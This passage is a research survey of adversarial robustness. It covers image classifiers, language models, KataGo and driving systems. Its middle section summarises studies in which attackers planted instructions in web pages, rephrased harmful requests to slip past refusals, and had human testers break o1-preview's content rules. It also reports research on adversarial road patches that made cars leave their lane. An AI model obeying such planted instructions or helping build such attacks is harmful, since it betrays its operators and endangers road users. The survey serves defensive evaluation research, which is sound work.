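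Zou and colleagues checked this with other attacks, including APGD and Square Attack. APGD is a more adaptive form of projected gradient descent. Square Attack changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help the attack, without using gradients. They also made adversarial images using the supervised network and tested the other networks on them. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10.

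| Training | PGD | APGD | Square Attack | Images made on the supervised network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 5.0% | 15.4% | 11.6% | 5.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 55.8% | 16.7% | 12.0% | 8.3% |
| Supervised, adversarial | 5.0% | 24.9% | 19.6% | 9.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, adversarial | 48.6% | 36.3% | 32.4% | 30.9% |

The numbers can be compared within each column but are hard to compare across columns, because the supervised network did better against APGD than against the simpler attack, which suggests that the attack budgets differed. Reinforcement learning alone gave almost no protection except against ordinary projected gradient descent.

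The attack had trouble finding harmful perturbations for the network trained with reinforcement learning, although they existed, because that network's gradients were much smaller than the supervised network's and less consistent in direction. Successive attack steps on the supervised network had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction). On the network trained with reinforcement learning, the similarity was about −0.2, so each step partly undid the one before.

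Combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training did give a gain that remained under the gradient-free attack, at 32.4% compared with 19.6% for supervised adversarial training. This is the most promising result in the paper, but its cause is uncertain. The reinforcement-learning networks trained for 2,000 passes through the data and the supervised ones for 100. If the adversarial versions followed the same schedules, the reinforcement-learning version also trained on about 20 times as many attacked images. A supervised network with equally long adversarial training would be a fairer comparison. The advantage was also smaller on harder datasets under some of the attacks.

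These results are also a reason for caution about the Atari agents. Zhang and colleagues attacked their most robust agents with 50 steps of projected gradient descent instead of 10 and found that the rewards fell no further. But the classifier trained with reinforcement learning withstood 250 steps of the same kind of attack and then failed against Square Attack. For one version of their method, Zhang and colleagues could also prove how many of the agent's actions would stay the same under any permitted perturbation, which is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the choice of attack. For agents without such a proof, an attack that uses no gradients would be a sensible next test.

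## Model size and adversarial defences in image classifiers, language models and Go programs

Researchers who study image classifiers widely believe that larger networks gain more from adversarial training, that changing the architecture can make a network harder to fool, and that a defence must be tested against adaptive attacks, which an adversary designs with knowledge of that defence. Language models and Go programs are a demanding test of these beliefs because their adversaries change words or game moves instead of pixels.

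### Network size on CIFAR-10

By 2024, the best ordinary classifiers labelled nearly all of CIFAR-10's test pictures correctly. The most robust ones labelled only about 71% correctly when an adversary could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) asked whether larger networks and more data would close the gap.

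They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million pictures. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, so they used image generators to make more. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the network and of its training set. For generated pictures as good as the originals, it is:

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

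N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow. E is the loss that would remain if both were infinitely large.

According to the fit, the network and the training set should grow at about the same rate, so with ten times the computation, each should be about three times as large. An earlier leading network, with 267 million parameters, was too big for its data by this standard. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same training computation to train a network with 79 million parameters on more images. It classified 71.6% of images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, about 1 point better than the larger network. Their best network used much more computation and reached 73.7% under attack and 93.7% on clean images.

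Scale has also helped on ImageNet. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) cites a network with about a billion parameters, adversarially trained on about 5 billion examples. The network reached 71% accuracy under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 4/255, more than 10 percentage points above earlier work.

On CIFAR-10, the 2024 result still seems to lead RobustBench, the main public leaderboard. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 networks there for this budget, none published after 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists the network by Bartoldson and colleagues in first place. Someone may have published a higher figure that the leaderboard doesn't include.

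The scaling law predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as the best network used. To find out why there would be a limit, three members of the research team labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network had got wrong, and they got about 64% of them right. Assuming they would have labelled all the other attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.5%.

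Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the pictures invalid because the attack had removed any clear sign of the original object or replaced it with another. At this attack budget, the original label therefore no longer fits about 7% of the test set, and no defence should be expected to recover it. Excluding the invalid pictures raises the network's accuracy to 79.5%.

The close match between the predicted limit and the human score is less convincing than it looks, because the prediction extrapolates far beyond any trained network and the human score comes from three people looking at pictures made to fool a network. An attack aimed at people could lower their accuracy further. The count of invalid pictures is better evidence that the benchmark is flawed.

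### Size in language models

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, ran a similar study on text. They used Pythia, a family of ten open language models trained on the same public text, and the more capable Qwen2.5 family. They turned each model into a classifier by replacing its output layer. The Pythia classifiers ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and the Qwen2.5 classifiers from 0.5 billion to 14 billion.

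The six classification tasks included detecting spam, deciding whether a film review was positive, and checking whether two passwords matched. Each attack added a short string to the text and succeeded if it changed a classifier's answer from right to wrong. The researchers tried random strings and strings found by two search methods, one of which needed access to the model's gradients.

Without adversarial training, larger language models were not reliably more robust. In classifying film reviews, the gradient-based attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. In spam detection, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no visible difference in a task that compared the lengths of two words. The Qwen2.5 results were also mixed.

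In one of Howe and colleagues' tasks, Qwen2.5 models wrote answers to harmful questions, and the larger models were consistently harder to attack. The models had safety training, however, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of size.

Larger models are also not always more robust to text changes that no adversary has chosen. *FLUKE* (2025) altered maths problems in 11 ways, such as misspelling words or adding a negation, and tested three Llama 3.1 models. The average score for lost robustness, where lower is better, was 10.4 for the model with 8 billion parameters, 3.8 for the one with 70 billion and 5.4 for the one with 405 billion. All three had difficulty with negation. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) tested models on text divided into unusual units. On multilingual maths problems, the relative drop in score was 21% for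 a model with 4 billion parameters and 16% for one with 14 billion, although the two scored about the same on text divided in the usual way. Together with the attack results, these findings suggest that extra parameters help most with superficial changes, and that adding more can stop helping.

### Adversarial training on text

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers in rounds. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 successful or attempted attacks to a growing pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary text. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. With more rounds, the rate fell below 5% for models of every size.

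Larger language models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computation overall because each round required more. They kept their initial advantage but didn't extend it. The belief that larger networks gain more from adversarial training therefore holds for text when adversarial examples are limited, but not when computation is. The CIFAR-10 results are consistent with this, since the smaller network did better when both had the same training computation.

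Adversarial training usually left accuracy on ordinary text unchanged or improved it, whereas the ResNet50 that Salman and colleagues trained lost 13 points on ImageNet. This may be because these text attacks only add a string and leave the original words intact, so the text still contains the information needed to classify it correctly. Defending against an adversary who could rewrite the whole text might reduce accuracy more.

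The defence worked against some new attacks but not others. Models trained against the gradient-based search also resisted the weaker search, whatever their size. When the attacker put the string near the end of the text instead of at the very end, larger models kept most of their robustness and smaller ones kept less. When the string came at the beginning, no model was reliably robust. A spam filter could therefore pass every test with text added at the end and still fail when a spammer adds it at the beginning.

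### When the attacker also spends more

A defence that stops today's attack may fail against the same attack run for longer. Howe and colleagues measured how much computation an attacker needed to succeed 2% of the time, and how this changed as the defender did more adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the relationship for a model of size N is roughly a straight line:

$$\log C_{\text{attack}}\approx s\,\log C_{\text{defence}}+k_N$$

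C is the computation each side uses, s is the slope, and k_N sets the height of the line. With a slope of 1, an attacker would have to double their computation every time the defender doubled theirs. The slope was below 1 for every model size in the Pythia spam experiment. If it were 0.5, for example, the attacker could keep up with a doubling of the defender's computation by using only 41% more.

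Larger models took more computation to attack for the same amount of computation used on defence. Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this continues as models grow. That is a long extrapolation from one task, and extra defence computation raised the computation needed for an attack even less when the attack method or the position of the added text changed. The better-supported finding is that a robustness score should be reported with the amount of computation the attacker used.

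### More reasoning instead of more parameters

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so their operators can also spend more computation on each answer. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether this extra computation made two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, more robust to attacks they had not been adversarially trained against.

In one group of tests, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. More reasoning sometimes raised the attacker's success rate at first, apparently because a model with very little reasoning couldn't carry out the attacker's request, but eventually brought it close to zero. More reasoning led to similar improvements when a web page contained hidden instructions.

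More reasoning gave little protection when an automated attacker rephrased requests for harmful information. The attacker could often remove the harmful intent from the wording, leaving a question that the model's policy arguably allowed it to answer. Zaremba and colleagues attribute the result to unclear rules and to the way they scored the answers. Their explanation is plausible, but outsiders can find it hard to distinguish a loophole in the rules from a weakness in the model.

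Forty human testers also tried to break o1-preview's content rules without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They kept going until they had 20 successful attacks at each of five levels, and then tried 80 attacks from the other levels on each one:

| Reasoning level | Attacks from other levels that worked | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
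| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |

The highest level about doubled the effort that a new attack took, but people who kept trying still succeeded. The top three levels were almost equally vulnerable to reused attacks. Testing with only those attacks would have hidden both the difference between levels 4 and 5 and the success of persistent attackers.

Zaremba and colleagues also tested a version of o1 on images that other researchers had altered to fool Google's Bard. Accuracy on these images rose with more reasoning, but so did accuracy on the unaltered images. Nobody had designed the alterations for o1, so this experiment doesn't show that reasoning would protect an image classifier from an adaptive attack.

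An adversary who knows that a model relies on reasoning can attack that reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found that some text made o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to mislead, while o1-preview was much more resistant. An operator could watch for unusually short reasoning, but an attacker might then look for text that makes the model reason at length without improving its answer.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the main test on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They varied the reasoning limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens (short pieces of text). One model, QwQ-32B, ignored about 35% of planted instructions at the lowest limit and 75% at the highest. Its success rate at keeping a secret rose from about 60% to 80%. As in the OpenAI study, longer reasoning made little difference to how models handled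 harmful requests.

The result reversed when Wu and colleagues assumed that the attacker could read the reasoning and counted any forbidden content in it as a failure. The score of one 14-billion-parameter model on planted instructions then fell from about 90% to below 20% as the limit rose. They explain this with a simple bound. If every token has at least a probability p of revealing something forbidden, the chance of a failure within L tokens is:

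$$\Pr[\text{failure within }L\text{ tokens}]\;\ge\;1-(1-p)^L$$

If each token independently has a one in 10,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. How much a failure matters depends on what the attacker wants. A password that appears in visible reasoning has leaked, whatever the final answer contains. But an attacker who wants the model to send an email gains nothing if the model considers the instruction and then ignores it.

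*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning adds more robustness to models that are already fairly robust, for example because of adversarial training, and that model size didn't explain the pattern. The paper proposes that reasoning helps more when the attacked input resembles the training data. If this is right, longer reasoning complements adversarial training, and an operator can't rely on it to protect a model that hasn't been adversarially trained.

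### Defending a Go program

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones, trying to surround territory and capture each other's groups of stones. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human, but earlier researchers trained an adversary that beat it in 97% of games. The adversary lured KataGo into building a ring-shaped group and then captured it. Otherwise, the adversary plays so badly that amateurs can beat it.

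In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) thought that Go programs should be easy to defend because the rules limit what an adversary can do, every finished game has a clear winner, and people can easily learn to avoid the ring trick. The team tested three defences.

KataGo's developer had already added the first defence by starting a small share of training games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which the ring trick was a threat. For the second, Tseng and colleagues alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against an adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer and trained it from scratch by having it play against itself.

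They then trained new adversaries against each defended program. The adversaries could query the program's network without limit but had no access to its weights. The table gives the results by the number of visits, or search steps, the defended program made before each move. KataGo plays at a superhuman level from about 64 visits.

| Defended program | New adversary | Visits | Adversary's wins |
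|---|---|---|---|
| Special positions, December 2023 | A different trick | 512 | 91% |
| Special positions, December 2023 | Ring trick | 4,096 | 65% |
| Special positions, May 2024 | Ring trick | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | The same | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring trick | 65,536 | 78% |

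The defences that used adversarial training worked well against the old attack. The program trained on special positions never lost to the original adversary. After nine rounds, the defended program also beat almost every earlier adversary in the series, given enough search. The new adversaries removed most of this protection, often with little computation. The one that won 81% of its games used less than 5% of the computation that had gone into the defended program.

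Most of the new adversaries used variations on the ring trick, with different shapes or different stones inside the ring. A human player would see little difference between them. The program apparently learned to recognise the particular rings in its training games but not the general danger, much as the text classifiers learned to resist strings at the end of the text but not at the beginning.

More search helped the defended Go program, as more reasoning had helped the language models. The adversary with the 81% win rate won only 4% of its games when the program used eight times as much search. But other adversaries still won about half their games at 65,536 visits, so extra computation during play did not protect against every attack.

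The Go-playing vision transformer helps test the belief about architecture. Transformers often did better than convolutional networks under image corruption, and Tseng and colleagues cite evidence that they also resist image attacks modestly better, though other researchers dispute this. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks fail on rings because they judge a group from local patterns. However, the original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, still won 2.5% of its games against this one at 512 visits. An adversary trained to beat the transformer won 78% at the highest setting.

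Convolution therefore can't be the only cause, although it could still contribute. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program plays only opponents that share its blind spots. Their transformer was also weaker than KataGo and needed 32,768 visits to reach the level of top human players. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. The tested transformer's losses are strong evidence against relying on a change of architecture as a defence, but they don't allow a fair comparison of the two designs.

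### Evaluation lessons for language models

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes that an adversary can often reduce a classifier with superhuman accuracy to the level of random guessing. The Go results extend this finding to programs that play at a superhuman level. In both cases, researchers could agree on what counted as a failure. In *Position* (2025), Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue that language models make adversarial problems harder to define, solve and evaluate, and that another decade of work may produce little meaningful progress.

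An attack on an image classifier has a clear goal and a perturbation budget, whereas an attack on a language model may use any text and may aim for "harmful" output, which has no formal definition. Researchers often use a second language model to judge whether the output is harmful, but that model can make mistakes and can also be attacked. A company may also change its model without notice, so others can't repeat the test.

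Rando and colleagues also consider objections. One is that preventing a forbidden output might be easier than classifying images, because the model should never produce that output in any context. They reply that people can express the same dangerous knowledge in many ways, or split a request into harmless-looking parts. Another objection is that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true on average, but say the worst case has barely improved.

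The contrast with images is perhaps slightly overstated, since the CIFAR-10 budget allows some changes that alter what a picture shows. The researchers could identify and remove those pictures, but they have no similar way to list every text that a language model should refuse. An engineer therefore can't assume that a fixed budget will cover the attacks that matter for language models.

The advice to use adaptive attacks carries over much better. *Securing Connected & Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), a survey of attacks on driving systems, recommends testing defences outside the image domain because most research concentrates on images. In text and in Go, adaptive attacks found failures that the original attacks had missed. Rando and colleagues recommend starting with narrow problems that have a clear measure of success, and the spam classifiers and maths tasks are examples. Robustness on these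 tasks doesn't show that a chatbot is safe, but a defence that fails on them is unlikely to work on a vaguer problem.

Passing an adaptive test is weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than for an image classifier. Gradient-based searches usually find stronger attacks on image classifiers than people do, but Rando and colleagues report that people still find the strongest attacks on language models. A developer who runs only an automated search may miss the attacks that work best. Skilled human testers should know how the defence works and have time to adapt to it. The developer should report how many attempts they made and how many succeeded.

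## From misread images to unsafe vehicle behaviour

When a spam filter passes an attacker's message or a Go program loses a game, the attack has already done its damage. In a car, a misread image is a component-level failure. It leads to a system-level failure, such as running a stop sign, only if the rest of the car doesn't correct it.

### From the camera to the brakes

Many driving systems are chains of modules. For a stop sign, the steps are:

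1. The detector draws a box around the sign in one camera image.
2. The tracker links boxes across frames. It starts a track after several detections in a row and deletes it after several misses in a row, so a short gap changes nothing.
3. The planner uses the tracked objects to choose a path and a speed, such as a stop at the line.
4. The controller turns the plan into braking and steering commands, within the vehicle's physical limits.
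5. The car moves, and the camera takes the next image from the new position, so an early steering error can make later ones worse.

Missing the sign matters only if the tracker has no record of it when the car has to start braking. Ignoring any delay before the brakes act, the stopping distance is:

$$d=\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Braking hard at 6 m/s², a car needs about 10 m to stop from 25 mph, 15 m from 30 mph and 20 m from 35 mph. A detector that first finds a stop sign at 30 m therefore causes no danger at these speeds, even if it missed the sign in every earlier frame.

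### Altered stop signs

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) measured both kinds of failure for stop signs that other researchers had altered to hide them from object detectors. They tested three published attacks (RP₂, SIB and FTE) on four detectors.

They printed the signs at full size, placed them at the roadside and filmed them from 45 m down to 4 m. They then ran the detectors on the video and measured the detection rate in each of nine distance ranges. Next, they drove a simulated car towards stop signs in a digital copy of San Francisco. The car had a standard tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving system, and ordinary speed and steering controllers. If a detector had missed the printed sign in 60% of frames at some distance, the simulation randomly deleted 60% of the detections at that distance.

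| Detector | Attack | Frames missed, averaged over distance | Stop signs run |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | RP₂ | 71.2% | 0% |
| YOLO v3 | SIB | 53.1% | 0% |
| YOLO v3 | FTE | 53.3% | 0% |
| YOLO v5 | FTE | 41.0% | 0% |
| Faster R-CNN | SIB | 5.2% | 0% |

Each zero covers ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph. Wang and colleagues explain that the tracker always had a record of the sign before the car reached its minimum braking distance. At 30 mph, for example, the car needed about 15 m to stop. YOLO v3 still detected the SIB-altered sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 m.

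The average miss rates also include frames in which the detector would have missed an ordinary sign. The next table gives the percentage of frames missed at each distance for two of the detectors.

| Distance | YOLO v2, ordinary sign | YOLO v2, altered sign | YOLO v5, ordinary sign | YOLO v5, altered sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 0 | 41.8 | 0 | 8.8 |
| 5–10 m | 0 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10–15 m | 28.7 | 23.8 | 0 | 0 |
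| 15–20 m | 68.7 | 65.4 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 20–25 m | 100 | 99.9 | 1.3 | 11.8 |
| 25–30 m | 100 | 100 | 10.6 | 51.6 |
| 30–35 m | 100 | 100 | 47.7 | 96.1 |
| 35–40 m | 100 | 100 | 74.7 | 100 |
| 40–45 m | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average | 66.4 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 41.0 |

The attack with the highest score in the study, 71.2%, raised YOLO v2's average miss rate by only 5 points, mostly at distances too short for the car to stop. YOLO v2 never detected an ordinary sign beyond 20 m, so the attack could not make it worse there, and the high score mainly reflects this short detection range.

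This also makes one of the zero violation counts doubtful. A car that needs 20 m to stop and can't detect signs beyond 20 m should run ordinary stop signs too. Wang and colleagues list no violations for YOLO v2 at 35 mph, but a later table omits its runs at 30 and 35 mph, apparently because the car also ran unaltered signs. YOLO v5 provides better evidence, since it detected the altered sign in 88% of frames between 20 and 25 m and the car stopped in all 30 runs.

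The result still depends on the rest of the car, including how hard it brakes. Wang and colleagues tested the same attack on YOLO v5 at 35 mph with three trackers and two braking strengths, and the car ran the stop sign in 18% of runs on average. With Apollo's tracker settings, it never ran the sign when braking at 6 m/s² but did in 20% of runs at 3.4 m/s². Stopping from 35 mph at the lower rate takes about 36 m, and at that distance YOLO v5 often misses unaltered signs too, so some of these violations might have happened without the attack.

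An improved attack that accounts for the vehicle's tracking and braking raised the violation rate by about 70 percentage points on average. The zero violation rates for the original attacks therefore show only that those attacks were badly suited to a moving car, not that cars are safe from altered signs.

Results on commercial cars also suggest that memory protects against missed detections. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found that attacks from academic research worked every time against certain functions of some commercial systems but, overall, much less often than expected. The paper suggests that a major reason is spatial memorization, a common design in which the system remembers signs by their location.

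### Runs of missed frames

A simple calculation shows how much a tracker can help. Suppose a detector misses 70% of frames, and each miss is independent of the others. The chance that it misses all of ten given consecutive frames is:

$$0.7^{10}\approx 0.028$$

The chance of missing the sign in ten given frames in a row is about 2.8%. The tracker settings that Wang and colleagues took from other systems delete an object after 5, 6 or 40 misses in a row. The chance is about 12% for six given frames and less than one in a million for 40. But a run of misses can start at any point as the car approaches, so over 40 frames, or two seconds at 20 frames per second, the chance of at least one run of ten misses is about 26%.

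Real frames aren't independent, because two images taken a twentieth of a second apart show nearly the same sign, from nearly the same angle and in the same light. If the detector misses the sign in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next. Suppose it still misses 70% of frames overall, but a miss is followed by another miss 95% of the time. The chance of missing ten given frames in a row is then:

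$$0.7\times 0.95^{9}\approx 0.44$$

The detector's average score is unchanged, but the chance of a ten-frame gap has risen from 2.8% to 44%. Correct detections also cluster, so the car may track the sign steadily on one approach and hardly at all on another.

*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) provides evidence of such clustering. In simulated driving scenes, printed patterns caused three driving models that combine vision and language to fail for 6.2 to 7.8 frames in a row, at distances of 10 to 25 m. With Apollo's settings, its tracker would delete an object after six missed frames.

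Wang and colleagues deleted detections independently within each distance range, so their simulation probably underestimates how often a car would lose track of a sign. That underestimate can't explain the result for YOLO v5 at 25 and 30 mph, because YOLO v5 missed almost no frames between 10 and 20 m. It could matter more for the car with gentle brakes, which has to start braking where the detector misses many frames.

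### Errors that reach the steering

Lane centring, which keeps a car in the middle of its lane, shows how a small error can build up. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) tested road patches that look like dirty repairs but make a network misread the shape of the lane. The patches targeted OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that runs on many ordinary cars.

OpenPilot limits how quickly the steering angle can change, so an error in a single frame can move the car sideways by at most 0.3 mm at 45 mph. If the same error continues, the steering angle grows in proportion to time, the car's heading with the square of time, and its sideways position with the cube. As a rough upper limit, eighteen frames (0.9 seconds) could therefore move the car by about 18³ × 0.3 mm, or 1.7 m. A shift of 0.735 m is enough to take a car out of a typical highway lane.

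Sato and colleagues tested 80 scenarios based on recorded drives and calculated how each steering command would change the next camera image. The car left its lane in at least 97.5% of them, after about 0.9 seconds on average, which is less than the 2.5 seconds an average driver takes to react. They also tested patches designed for single camera frames, which ignored how the car's movement changes later images. At a length of 36 m, these patches worked in 50% of scenarios, compared with 100% for the patches designed for the whole sequence. An attack that works on one image may therefore fail on a moving car, even if the car has no tracker to correct the error.

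In a simulator, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every run. The researchers then installed OpenPilot on a Toyota Camry, placed cardboard boxes beside the lane and drove at 45 km/h. The Camry hit the boxes in all ten trials with the attack and in none of the ten without it.

In the Camry trials, Sato and colleagues fed wrong lane positions directly into the software that runs after the lane detector, because safety and legal concerns kept them from putting a patch on the road. They tested the patch separately on a printed road at one-twelfth scale, where the system's camera and network produced a steering angle of 24.5°, close to the predicted 23.4°. The scale test covers the steps from patch to steering command, and the Camry trials cover those from wrong lane position to collision, but nobody tested the whole sequence in one real drive.

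The Camry trials also show why backup systems may not help. The lane departure warning never sounded, because it used the same misled lane detector. Automatic emergency braking never activated, and the collision warning sounded in only five trials, an average of 0.46 seconds before impact.

Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, tested attacks on small physical vehicles moving at 1 to 2 m/s. A ResNet-18 network predicts the point on the road the vehicle should aim for, and a controller converts that point into steering, with no tracker in between. They ran ten trials per attack. The table gives the average difference from normal steering, in the platform's own units, and the loss of frame rate.

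| Condition | Steering deviation | Frame rate lost |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.018 | – |
| One-step gradient attack | 0.272 | 21% |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.419 | 69% |
| False lane lines projected onto the road | 0.274 | none |
| Camera frames dropped | 0.083 | 75% |

Computing the attack on board the vehicle caused delays, so some of the deviation under projected gradient descent could have come from outdated images. But dropping frames withheld even more images from the controller and changed the steering much less, which suggests that the altered images caused most of the deviation.

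The two gradient attacks are hardly comparable to the small perturbations used against classifiers, because their budget was 1 in the network's normalised units, or about 57 on the 0–255 pixel scale. Projected gradient descent also started from a random point within this budget and took only ten steps of 0.01, so most of the perturbation was random noise. The projected lane lines are more relevant to real roads, because they worked through the camera without access to the software.

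Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't directly capture lane departures or collisions. They show that image errors affect the steering of a simple physical vehicle, as is likely when the network's output sets the steering directly. They don't show how often such a vehicle would crash or whether a more complex car would correct the error.

Recent simulations with more complex systems had mixed results. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) tested an attack on cars that share sensor data. The attack falsified the data so that a stopped vehicle seemed to be out of the way. The car braked late in four of ten cases, and the time left before a collision fell from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), a pattern carried by one pedestrian made a driving model report more stop signs, but the car never came to a full stop because of them.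 A variant with two patterns worked in up to half of the runs.

### How often researchers measure vehicle failure

Most research on these attacks never measures what the vehicle does. *SoK* (2022), a survey of security research on driving AI, reports that only 25.4% of the work it reviewed included any system-level evaluation. For camera-based object detection, the most studied component, the share was 7.4%.

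In *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024) looked for attacks that made a vehicle fail. They screened 9,748 search results for papers published from 2017 to January 2024 and followed references and citations, which gave them 50 papers to read. Only 21 of these reported both an attack on a deep-learning model and a failure of the whole vehicle. Eighteen of the 21 concern cars and three concern drones, and most of the attacks took place in simulators.

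The ratio of 21 to 9,748 exaggerates the gap, because the search also returned papers on unrelated kinds of attack. The ratio of 21 to 50 is more informative, since all 50 had looked relevant from their titles and abstracts. However, the 21 papers can't show how often a perception error leads to an accident, because they were included only if they reported a vehicle failure. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues also found a lack of research into why some attacks never affect the vehicle.

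### How component scores mislead

A component score can make an attack look more dangerous than it is if it counts changes in output that don't affect safety. In *Off the Rails* (2026), a patch with a random texture had a 100% success rate against one driving planner, but the planner's collision rate didn't change. The test used a single recorded drive.

A low error rate can also hide a serious problem. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) found this for trackers. Attacks aimed only at the detector had to succeed in over 98% of cases to affect tracking, but an attack designed for the tracker succeeded almost every time by altering three frames on average. In a ten-second video at 20 frames per second, three wrong frames are an error rate of 1.5%, which would look excellent in an ordinary detector test. The paper measured tracking failures, not collisions,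 but the Camry trials show that errors that are tiny in each frame can also make a vehicle crash.

Collision rates can also differ widely when the component score is the same. Wang and colleagues tested a printed T-shirt that other researchers had designed to hide pedestrians from detectors. YOLO v5 missed the pedestrian in 53% of frames, averaged over distance. The simulated car hit the pedestrian in none of ten runs at 25 mph, one of ten at 30 mph and six of ten at 35 mph. The detector and the T-shirt were the same at every speed, but a faster car has to detect the pedestrian from further away to stop in time.

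An engineer testing how well a car detects stop signs or pedestrians would learn more from the miss rate just beyond the stopping distance and the length of the longest gaps in detection than from an average over all frames. These numbers don't cover the planner, the brakes or any backup systems, so the engineer also has to test the whole vehicle. That test should count several kinds of accident, because a disturbed car may avoid one kind and have another, as *ReasonBreak* (2026) found in simulated driving.

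## From recorded driving data to driving in a feedback loop

Testing a whole vehicle is slow and can be dangerous, so researchers often test driving networks on recordings. In this open-loop test, they show a network the camera images from someone's drive and measure how much its steering commands differ from the driver's. An engineer who picks the network with the smallest error assumes that it will also drive best in a closed loop, where each command changes the next camera image.

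### How small errors compound

Most of these networks learn by imitation, which means that they train on recordings of an expert, either a person or a program with full knowledge of the simulated world. An expert rarely drifts towards a ditch, so the recordings seldom show how to steer away from one. A network that makes a small mistake can therefore reach a position it never saw in training, where it is more likely to make another mistake. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the possible cost of such compounding errors grows with the square of the length of the task:

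$$J(\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi^{*})+\varepsilon T^{2}$$

J is the expected total cost of a drive with T steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. The learned policy is π and the expert is π*. The error rate ε is the probability, averaged over steps, that the policy chooses a different action from the expert in situations the expert encounters. An open-loop test estimates ε.

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the policy makes 0.1 errors per drive on average. If each error affected only its own step, the extra cost would be at most 0.1, but the bound allows up to 10. The extra cost reaches 10 if all the errors happen at the first step, so that the policy errs at the start of one drive in ten and incurs the full cost at all 100 steps. If the errors are spread evenly over the drive, the worst case is about 5. Doubling the length of the drive quadruples the bound to 40.

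The bound assumes that the policy never recovers from an error. If it always returned to its lane within five steps, the extra cost would be at most 0.001 × 100 × 5, or 0.5. The bound is therefore a worst case for a policy with a good open-loop score, and actual driving may be much better. The bound also applies only if the error rate was measured in the conditions in which the car will drive, so an error rate from summer recordings puts no limit on the cost of driving in snow.

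### Whether recorded scores predict driving

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, measured the relationship in CARLA, a driving simulator with towns, traffic and weather. They trained 45 networks to steer from camera images and commands such as "turn left at the next intersection". The networks differed in depth, training method, and the amount and kind of training data. Each network then attempted 25 trips in a town and weather absent from its training data, while an automated expert controlled the throttle and brakes.

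The usual open-loop score is the mean squared difference between the network's steering angle and the expert's. Its correlation with the share of successful trips was only 0.39 in absolute value, so it accounted for about 15% of the variation in success. Codevilla and colleagues excluded the half of the models with the worst open-loop scores, which makes the result more relevant to an engineer choosing among good models but also tends to lower the correlation.

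Changing the recordings raised the correlation most, to 0.54 when they included random disturbances to the expert's steering and to 0.77 when they included two extra cameras pointing 30 degrees left and right. The side cameras show roughly the view from a car that has turned off course, so the test also measures whether the network can recover. One would expect this result if compounding errors cause many of the failures.

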